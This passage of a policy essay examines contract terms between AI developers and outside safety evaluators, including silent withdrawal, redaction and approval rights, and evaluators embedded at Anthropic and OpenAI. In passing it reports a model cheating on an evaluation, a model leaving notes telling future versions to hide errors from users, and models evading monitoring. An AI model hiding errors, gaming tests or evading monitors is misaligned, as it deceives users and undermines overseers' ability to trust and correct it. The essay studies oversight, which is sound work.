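Letting companies withdraw without a public announcement makes it easier to persuade cautious ones to take part, especially in a new kind of assessment. A company might leave for an innocent reason, such as a staff shortage, and people could still take an announcement as a sign that it had something to hide. METR might have had fewer participants in its pilot without this option.

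Companies with bad results have the most reason to leave an assessment. Suppose four companies join and two of them are due an adverse report. If one of those two leaves silently, the public sees three reports with one adverse, instead of four with two adverse.

| Who leaves (invented example) | Reports published | Adverse reports | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| One company due an adverse report | 3 | 1 | 33% |
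| Both companies due an adverse report | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Every published report in this example is accurate, and the evaluator has not softened any of them, but readers are still misled about the industry. If they knew that four companies had joined and one had left, they could work out that one or two of the four were due an adverse report. They would then put the true share between 25% and 50%, which is less precise but correct.

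METR's pilot produced a single public report on the industry, so if a company had left, METR would have had to describe the industry without that company's non-public evidence. Readers also can't tell from a list of four participants alone whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

Companies in the pilot could leave silently at any time until they approved the release of their information, and METR wrote its private reports before they gave that approval. This timing made the silent exit more valuable to the companies, because each could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. Even if none left, METR wrote the reports knowing that any of them could still leave.

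A narrower clause would let a company withdraw without public notice only until the evaluator shares its first results. After that, the evaluator could publish that the company had withdrawn and at what stage, but not speculate about why. The early exit would still reassure nervous companies. A company that expected bad results could also use it, but would have to decide before seeing any.

A stricter option is to announce the participants at the start, which I think is right for any assessment the public relies on, such as one that supports a model's release. For a first experiment with a new method, letting participants withdraw early without public notice is a reasonable compromise.

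### Limits on comparing companies

Developers can fairly object to comparisons when an evaluator did not test every company in the same way. One company may have allowed twice as much testing time as another, or shared more information about its failures. A ranking could then put the most open company at a disadvantage, and rivals would quote the ranking in their advertising.

Under its internal policy on commenting about developers, METR allows staff to make specific comparisons, such as saying that it found one company's model to perform better than another's on general autonomy tasks. Outside official communications, it asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no company has anything close to a certain capability. Staff must base any such comments on public information only.

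In the pilot, METR went further and avoided inviting comparisons on either capabilities or safety. METR describes this as one way its relationships with the companies affected the work, and does not describe it as a contract term. An evaluator can therefore restrict itself in ways that reading the contract would not reveal.

A report that avoids comparing companies can hide its most important result. Suppose that three companies' monitoring systems catch 90% of simulated attacks by AI agents and a fourth company's catches 30%. The average is 75%, which sounds tolerable. A report that gave only the average would conceal the fourth company's poor result, and that company would feel no pressure to improve.

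The contract can deal with unfair comparisons by requiring the evaluator to state any differences in access, time or methods next to the results. It should not stop the evaluator from publishing each company's results on the same scale. If a company refuses to be named, the evaluator should at least be able to give the full range of results, so readers know that a company had a result of 30%.

### Time and scope of access

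Developers have good reasons to limit an evaluation. Supporting one takes engineers' time, every extra person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak, and the developer may have a release date to meet. But a limit on access can also prevent evaluators from discovering a damaging problem.

Readers can also mistake the resulting report for a finding that the model is safe. SecureBio's four days with Astra were too few for many kinds of test, but a reader who sees only that an evaluator found no evidence of a danger may not ask how long it looked. More time does not always help. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might behave well only because they had learned to evade monitoring. It said that a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

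The contract should list the models, documents and staff the evaluator will have access to, and set a minimum number of working days. If the developer delivers something late, the evaluator should get the lost days back. The developer can refuse requests for anything not on the list, provided the evaluator can mention the refusal in its report.

The contract should also require the developer to identify the version of the model it provides, and to confirm later whether it released the same one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders match a test to a product without learning anything about how the model works. This would also make it harder to swap versions after the test.

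### Termination

A developer needs to be able to end an evaluation quickly if the evaluator leaks information or is hacked. This concern is realistic, since METR has had an API key stolen.

But removing the silent exit achieves little if the developer can still end the contract for any reason, because it can do so when the early results look bad. Many confidentiality agreements also require the recipient to return or destroy everything at the end, which would leave the evaluator with no evidence for a report.

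A better clause would let the developer suspend access immediately over a security problem but require it to give its reason in writing. The evaluator could still publish what it had found by then, subject to the usual redactions, and say that the work had ended early. It would keep its notes and test records in secure storage for a fixed period, perhaps two years, in case someone disputed the report.

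### Secrecy about the contract itself

Some contracts forbid evaluators from revealing their terms or even their existence. Before a release, this secrecy protects the developer's plans, because a rival could learn something just from hearing that a test is under way.

After a model is released, secrecy mostly serves to hide the contract's other restrictions. Readers can't take a developer's power to block a report into account if they don't know about it, and nobody will ask about a missing report if the evaluation itself was secret. METR's two reports on OpenAI models both opened with a note about OpenAI's approval right. If the contract had forbidden that note, readers would probably have assumed that METR was free to publish what it liked.

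An evaluator's own confidentiality policy can also limit what it publishes. METR's policy, for example, covers its funding and its relationships with developers, and classifies information by sensitivity. An organisation that trains its staff to be this careful could easily withhold facts that readers need to judge its independence. The contract should let the evaluator disclose the agreement and every term that affects publication once the model is public, and the evaluator's policy should require it to do so.

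### Which terms to refuse

An evaluator rarely gets every contract term it wants, so it should focus on resisting terms that a developer can use after seeing the results. These include approval of the conclusions, redactions not limited to an agreed list, late withdrawal without public notice, and termination at will. The evaluator can be more flexible about a strict list of secrets agreed before testing. At that point the developer doesn't know what the tests will show, so it can't easily write the list to exclude a particular finding.

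An evaluator can still have reasons to sign a bad contract. METR supports trying third-party evaluation without the friction of formal oversight, and the public learned more about GPT-5.6 Sol from a report that OpenAI could have blocked than it would have from no report. A small evaluator may also have no other way to gain experience.

An evaluator that accepts an approval right should tell readers how much they can rely on its report. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by warning readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer has an incentive to omit such a warning when it cites the evaluation in its own publications, so the contract should require the developer to include it.

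## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, after weeks of argument over what the evaluators could publish. Embedded evaluators can see much more than visiting evaluators, but they spend months alongside the people whose work they judge.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted all leading developers to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would assess a developer's models, check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Reuters reported that Amodei also wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial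 control".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". It wanted developers and assessors to agree on the scope before testing and to disclose their methods and conflicts, while still letting developers protect sensitive information.

These phrases were imprecise. Employees differ greatly in what they can see, and many never read another team's training records. A developer could also remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions, leave the conclusions unchanged, and still claim to respect the evaluator's editorial independence.

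On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter with stricter conditions. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories asked that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator. They also asked for no "other significant commercial business" between the two and no payment that depends on the findings. Reuters reports that the evaluators' letter also called for protection from retaliation.

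### Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic named

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture had bought earlier in the year. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find flaws, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards.

The appointment is hard to reconcile with the letter, because Accenture has significant commercial business with Anthropic by most definitions. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, as Stanciuc pointed out.

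Being a large customer could help Accenture as an evaluator. It can take its business elsewhere, which gives it bargaining power that a small nonprofit lacks, and it has a direct interest in knowing about flaws in a tool its staff rely on. But a customer can be satisfied if it learns about a flaw privately and the developer fixes it, whereas the public needs the evaluator to publish its findings.

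Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because the firm understands how businesses use AI. The arrangement is non-exclusive. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic's fees, but would not affect Accenture's use of Claude Code. Accenture could address this by keeping Faculty's evaluators out of any work that involves selling or installing Claude, and by publishing how much other business it does with Anthropic.

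In mid-October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. By then a different evaluator had moved in.

### The argument over who controls publication

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

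Both companies disputed the account:

- Anthropic said that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.
- OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

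These replies are narrower than they first appear. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI's denial covers only the full text. Both companies described their positions at the time Reuters asked, so their replies could be accurate even if they had wanted more control a week earlier. The confidentiality clause in the contract Reuters saw is weaker evidence about these talks because it shows terms developers already used with evaluators, not what either company wanted from embedded ones.

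According to one source, the two sides discussed having the developer's employees observe embedded teams to stop them from taking secrets to a rival. This might prevent some leaks, but few employees would criticise their employer to an evaluator with a colleague watching.

The two sides also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered their whole organisation, it would depend on a single company for its deepest access. Applying the ban only to individuals would protect secrets nearly as well, provided the organisation kept its teams apart.

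On 14 October, METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

According to Reuters, six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

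The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly describe and dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted content. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, METR needed each company to approve the non-public information it disclosed.

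CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* say Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and architecture, while Reuters and Clubic say METR cannot see them at all. Both could be true, since METR might come across excluded material by accident. But if METR never sees this information, readers lose nothing when it is redacted, and what matters is which other categories Anthropic can redact. For instance, Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and METR would need both to judge how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

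METR's team is the only one in the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations, with the access Anthropic chooses to give | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval; redactions that the evaluator can dispute |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic says newer evaluators start with less because it first wants to see that they are skilled and can keep secrets. This is a reasonable argument for limiting access, since a leak can't be undone. It is a weaker argument for approval rights, because a first-tier evaluator sees little and a redaction right would protect that information just as well. To avoid rewarding friendly reports with deeper access, Anthropic could publish its criteria for moving up a tier and give rejected evaluators written reasons.

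Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so Hugging Face would need to disclose its parent company's business with Anthropic.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The dispute over why they were fired involves their contact with outside evaluators.

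Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

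OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never fired anyone for doing so. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

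Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both accounts involve contact with people outside the company, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules and whether OpenAI used those rules as a pretext. Outsiders can't settle this without evidence that neither side has published. Staff might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what an investigation needed, and a company might also enforce such a rule selectively against its critics.

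Whoever is right, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs has good reason to say less to an evaluator, especially if the rules are unclear. The researchers warned of this chilling effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. A developer that wants its staff to speak freely should tell them in writing what they can share with an embedded evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

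The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. But OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and METR was one of the four it announced the following month.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It described them as a first phase and said they supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can use model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

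Each agreement covers a specific job:

- Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
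- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs after a model's main training.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The work has a clear motive, because OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

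OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect the conclusions.

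METR has more freedom to choose what to examine. Within the chosen training run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more. This makes it more likely to find a problem nobody anticipated, though only in that run.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to independent evaluation, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work on his blog, thezvi, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing so much money suggests some independence, but working for a possible future buyer still creates a conflict of interest. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, and its reports should disclose any acquisition talks.

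It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Goodfire or Transluce. Apollo normally charges a market-rate fee, while METR's funding rule forbids it to take one.

### What OpenAI's employees can tell Apollo

Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

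Apollo also works under an attestation rule. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitoring systems was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it and Apollo's agreement didn't give it access to the records, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement relevant to Apollo's conclusion about monitoring.

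There are good reasons for a rule like this. The engineer might be wrong or be describing a planned test, and publishing a rumour would be unfair to OpenAI and embarrassing for Apollo. But checking a claim usually means asking a second person or looking at the records, and OpenAI controls access to both, so the right to report a refusal is essential. That right would be stronger if OpenAI had a deadline to answer and missing it counted as a refusal.

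The rule on unauthorised employees is harder to defend. An employee who wants to report a problem their manager is hiding would presumably have to let OpenAI know they had approached an evaluator. After the October dismissals, few people are likely to try. OpenAI could let any employee speak privately to Apollo and still protect its secrets by keeping the attestation rule for what Apollo publishes.

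### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics say these agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

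thezvi takes a more favourable view of the programme but agrees that it does not meet the pledge. It praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. However, OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise, which thezvi reads as a sign of retreat.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet authorised, and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's outside assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

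The critics are right to object to the term "employee-like", since an employee doesn't usually need permission for each colleague they talk to. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting small, but not of using that term. The pledge may still have been a good one. Four focused investigations might find more than a single team with general access and no particular question, and OpenAI's programme covers several methods that Anthropic's agreement with METR may not.

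Anthropic gives METR broad access with a list of exclusions, so METR can follow any clue that doesn't lead into an excluded area. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods, and Apollo needs permission to follow a clue outside them. OpenAI could reduce this difference by letting evaluators publish each request for wider access and whether OpenAI agreed.

### The terms side by side

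Neither company appears to have published its full contracts, so this comparison relies on announcements and press coverage. "Not reported" means that a term does not appear in either type of source.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Faculty | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI with Goodfire or Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, with listed exclusions | Unsettled in October | Agreed claims, models, periods and employees | One large training run; monitoring planned | Goodfire: training runs. Transluce: alignment tests |
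| Payment by the developer | None; METR uses its own funds | Yes | Not reported | None, under METR's funding rule | Not reported |
| Developer's approval | No | Not reported; Anthropic reserves it for new firms | None over conclusions; attestation for employees' statements | Not reported; OpenAI denies seeking it for full reports | Not reported; same general denial |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Not reported | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information |
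| Right to describe redactions | Yes, and to dispute them | Not reported | Yes, including their effect on conclusions | Can disclose major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice | Same as METR |
| Early exit | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Exclusivity | No; METR also works with OpenAI | No | Not reported | No; METR also works inside Anthropic | Not reported |

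The row on early exit is the most worrying. The companies have named their evaluators, so they can't hide that these agreements existed, but a developer might still end one when the first results look bad. Apollo's pilot is also due to end after four months. If OpenAI decides whether to renew it before Apollo publishes its second report, Apollo will be writing that report while it waits for the decision. OpenAI and Apollo could avoid this by settling the renewal early or postponing the decision until both reports are out.

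METR is the only evaluator embedded at both companies. This makes it less dependent on either company, but it also means the public relies more on a single evaluator. AFP reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities.

### Does working inside a company create a new conflict?

Embedding was partly a response to a problem with short visits, which give evaluators fewer chances to notice missing data than being there every day does. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. According to Reuters, they made three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after noticing gaps in the data.

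But people who work in a company for months start to see things its way. They learn why a safeguard was late and how hard staff worked to fix it, and a problem that would shock a visitor may come to seem normal. They eat lunch with the people their report will criticise. This effect is often called familiarity, and it can influence people with no financial stake in the company or previous ties to it. Anthropic asked its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, which makes the team better informed but also increases this risk.

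Familiarity would probably affect evaluators' emphasis and tone before it affected the facts they report. METR and Redwood, whose investigators had spent only six days at OpenAI, edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said the feedback did not lead them to remove anything else important to their conclusions. Some of the edits may have made the report fairer, but an outsider would struggle to tell a fairer tone from a friendlier one.

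Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers to the public early.

The comparison with bank examiners supports giving evaluators access but weakens the claim that they are independent. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and entered the arrangement voluntarily. Ending it would bring Anthropic a good deal of bad publicity, which gives METR some protection, though much less than a law would.

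Even examiners with legal powers can become too close to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report described a culture of excessive deference to the banks. He relied largely on interviews, so he couldn't measure how much this deference mattered. But AI evaluators have less authority than those supervisors had, and probably more reason to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate.

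Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison for a different reason in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He thinks six people can't audit a leading AI developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. Krell has no inside knowledge of the agreement, but the difference in staffing supports his objection. METR can reduce the problem by publishing a list of what its team did not examine.

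METR already has a long relationship with Anthropic. It lists seven publications about Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026. Two of them, both reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, came out after the embedded team began working inside the company.

The obvious remedy is for METR to rotate staff gradually, for example by replacing two of the six every six months. Once the rotation was established, nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and four experienced people would remain after each change. US law bars a bank's senior examiners from taking a job at that bank for a year after they leave the regulator. No such law covers AI evaluators, so METR would have to rely on staff to promptly report any talks about taking a job at a company they evaluate.

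Another remedy is to have someone outside the developer review the embedded team's judgment calls. Anthropic's security rules make this difficult. METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes the colleagues best placed to notice if the team has become too sympathetic to Anthropic. Anthropic could solve this by clearing one or two senior METR staff to read everything the team reads, on condition that they never work from Anthropic's offices.

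## Disclosing the contract terms

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, opens by describing what METR could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers this only because its agreement allowed it to. Without this disclosure, readers might have thought that METR had drawn strong conclusions from weak evidence.

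### The FrontierMath funding case

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models. Epoch announced it in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and did not mention that OpenAI was paying for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch named OpenAI as a funder for the first time that day, in an update to its paper on the test.

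Many of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. TechCrunch covered the resulting complaints in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (January 2025). Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said that six major contributors had not known OpenAI would get access that other companies lacked. Most of them were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

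Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said its contract with OpenAI barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. He said Epoch should have insisted on openness with its contributors as a condition of the deal. In *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back.

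This access mattered because OpenAI could have inflated its score by training the model on the answers. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and nobody has shown that it did. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested innocent reasons for the gap between the two scores, such as OpenAI using more computing power or a different selection of problems.

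The secrecy did harm even if OpenAI earned its score honestly. The mathematicians lost the chance to refuse the work, and anyone who read Epoch's paper before 20 December had no reason to ask who else could see the answers. Epoch's current disclosure commitments would presumably cover both OpenAI's commissioning of the problems and its access to them.

### The case for publishing the terms

The main argument for publishing contract terms is that readers can't weigh a report without knowing what its authors were forbidden to write. Suppose an evaluator tests a model for three dangers and finds one of them. If the developer blocks that finding, the evaluator can still truthfully report that it found no sign of the other two. This will probably reassure readers who don't know about the developer's right to block findings, while those who do will ask what happened to the third test.

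METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how knowing the contract terms can change how people read a report. METR did not trust its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, because the model cheated. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, partly based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers who know that OpenAI had the right to block conclusions based on non-public information can see that it may have been able to block one of the report's most important conclusions.

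Publishing contract terms also helps evaluators refuse worse ones. An evaluator that hasn't seen other contracts can't easily tell whether a clause is standard or unusually strict. If it can point to better terms in a competitor's contract with the same developer, the developer has to explain why it is offering less. Evaluators also have a reason to bargain harder if they know their terms will be published, because they will have to defend what they signed.

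For a pilot at OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents and agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, as they could in some earlier work. They said they expected more transparency in future. Now that this restriction is public, the next evaluator can ask OpenAI to drop it.

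Finally, published terms let outsiders compare developers. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected what developers and evaluators had disclosed about testing time. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. Google had given outside testers "a number of weeks" with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is too vague to compare with other developers' testing times. Developers would need to publish exact dates to allow that comparison.

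Contract terms have to be compared agreement by agreement, because a developer can offer the same evaluator different terms for different jobs. In October, Anthropic announced that it would limit redactions to narrow categories for METR's embedded team, but it could redact any non-public information from METR's November report. Someone who had read only the October announcement would have misunderstood the redaction terms for the November report.

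### Objections

Most of the contract terms readers need are not commercially sensitive. A rival learns nothing useful from knowing that an evaluator had to give seven days' notice or worked without pay. Developers can object to disclosing some other terms, because a list of the models an evaluator may use could reveal an unreleased product, and a list of forbidden subjects could show rivals where to look. An evaluator can describe these terms generally, or wait to publish them until the model is on sale.

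METR acknowledged that it could not clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing the information they were meant to protect, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Careful readers can use such notices to decide how far to accept the conclusions. For example, thezvi accepted that progress had sped up but flagged the missing analysis of bottlenecks.

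A second objection is that publication could weaken small evaluators' bargaining position. A developer might make an exception for one evaluator but refuse if every other evaluator will then demand the same. Some evidence for this comes from a very different market. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete suppliers had agreed with individual customers, hoping to increase competition. Prices instead rose by 15% to 20% within a year. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) attributes the rise to publication making it easier for the few suppliers to avoid undercutting each other.

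The few leading AI developers could similarly settle on the strictest terms that evaluators accept from any of them. But developers invite evaluators partly to look trustworthy, whereas a concrete supplier doesn't lose customers' trust by charging a high price. Disclosing that a developer can veto a report makes the report less useful to the developer as well as to the public. Small evaluators probably also gain more than large ones from seeing other contracts, because they have less experience and fewer lawyers. A small evaluator that would lose the work by insisting on full disclosure could at least insist on disclosing any approval right.

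The most serious objection to disclosure is that it can take the place of removing the conflict. An evaluator that has published an embarrassing term may feel it has done its duty, while the developer keeps the power the term gives it. METR told readers that OpenAI could block some of its conclusions, but disclosure left that power in place. A policy can reduce this risk by requiring the evaluator to explain, beside each disclosed conflict, why it did not remove the conflict and what it did instead. The objection is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but it does not justify secrecy, which would not make a bad term any less harmful.

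### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was higher, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

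Advisers suggested about $20 on average when they kept this incentive secret and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but by less than $3, which did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 for guessers who had not been told, and they earned less money.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel that a warning has given them permission to be biased. The guessers found it hard to ignore a number once they had heard it and had no way of knowing how much to subtract.

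Unlike these advisers, an AI evaluator has a reputation to lose and works with the same companies and readers for years. It also publishes evidence along with its conclusion, while the advisers gave only a number. But readers of a safety report have the same difficulty as the guessers. If the evaluator writes only that "the developer reviewed this report", readers don't know how much to discount the report.

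Disclosure has worked better when people could still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn down the incentive that created it. An evaluator should therefore commit, before negotiating a contract, to publishing its terms, because a decision to disclose made after signing can no longer influence them.

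Readers can also react too bluntly to a disclosure. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, the US National Institutes of Health, or no funder. Of the 503 doctors they contacted, 269 replied.

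The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high when the trial was rigorous as when it was of medium quality. But their odds were also about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the same trial had public funding (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71), and this effect was similar whether the trial was good or bad.

Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the journal that published the study, argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. But the doctors' caution may have been sensible, because the Cochrane review discussed earlier found that standard quality checks did not explain why manufacturers' studies were more favourable. Still, a good evaluator will be frustrated if readers discount its careful work as much as a competitor's sloppy work.

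The two experiments with doctors and coin jars suggest some rules for writing a disclosure:

- Describe the developer's power precisely and name the conclusions it could have affected, so readers know what to discount.
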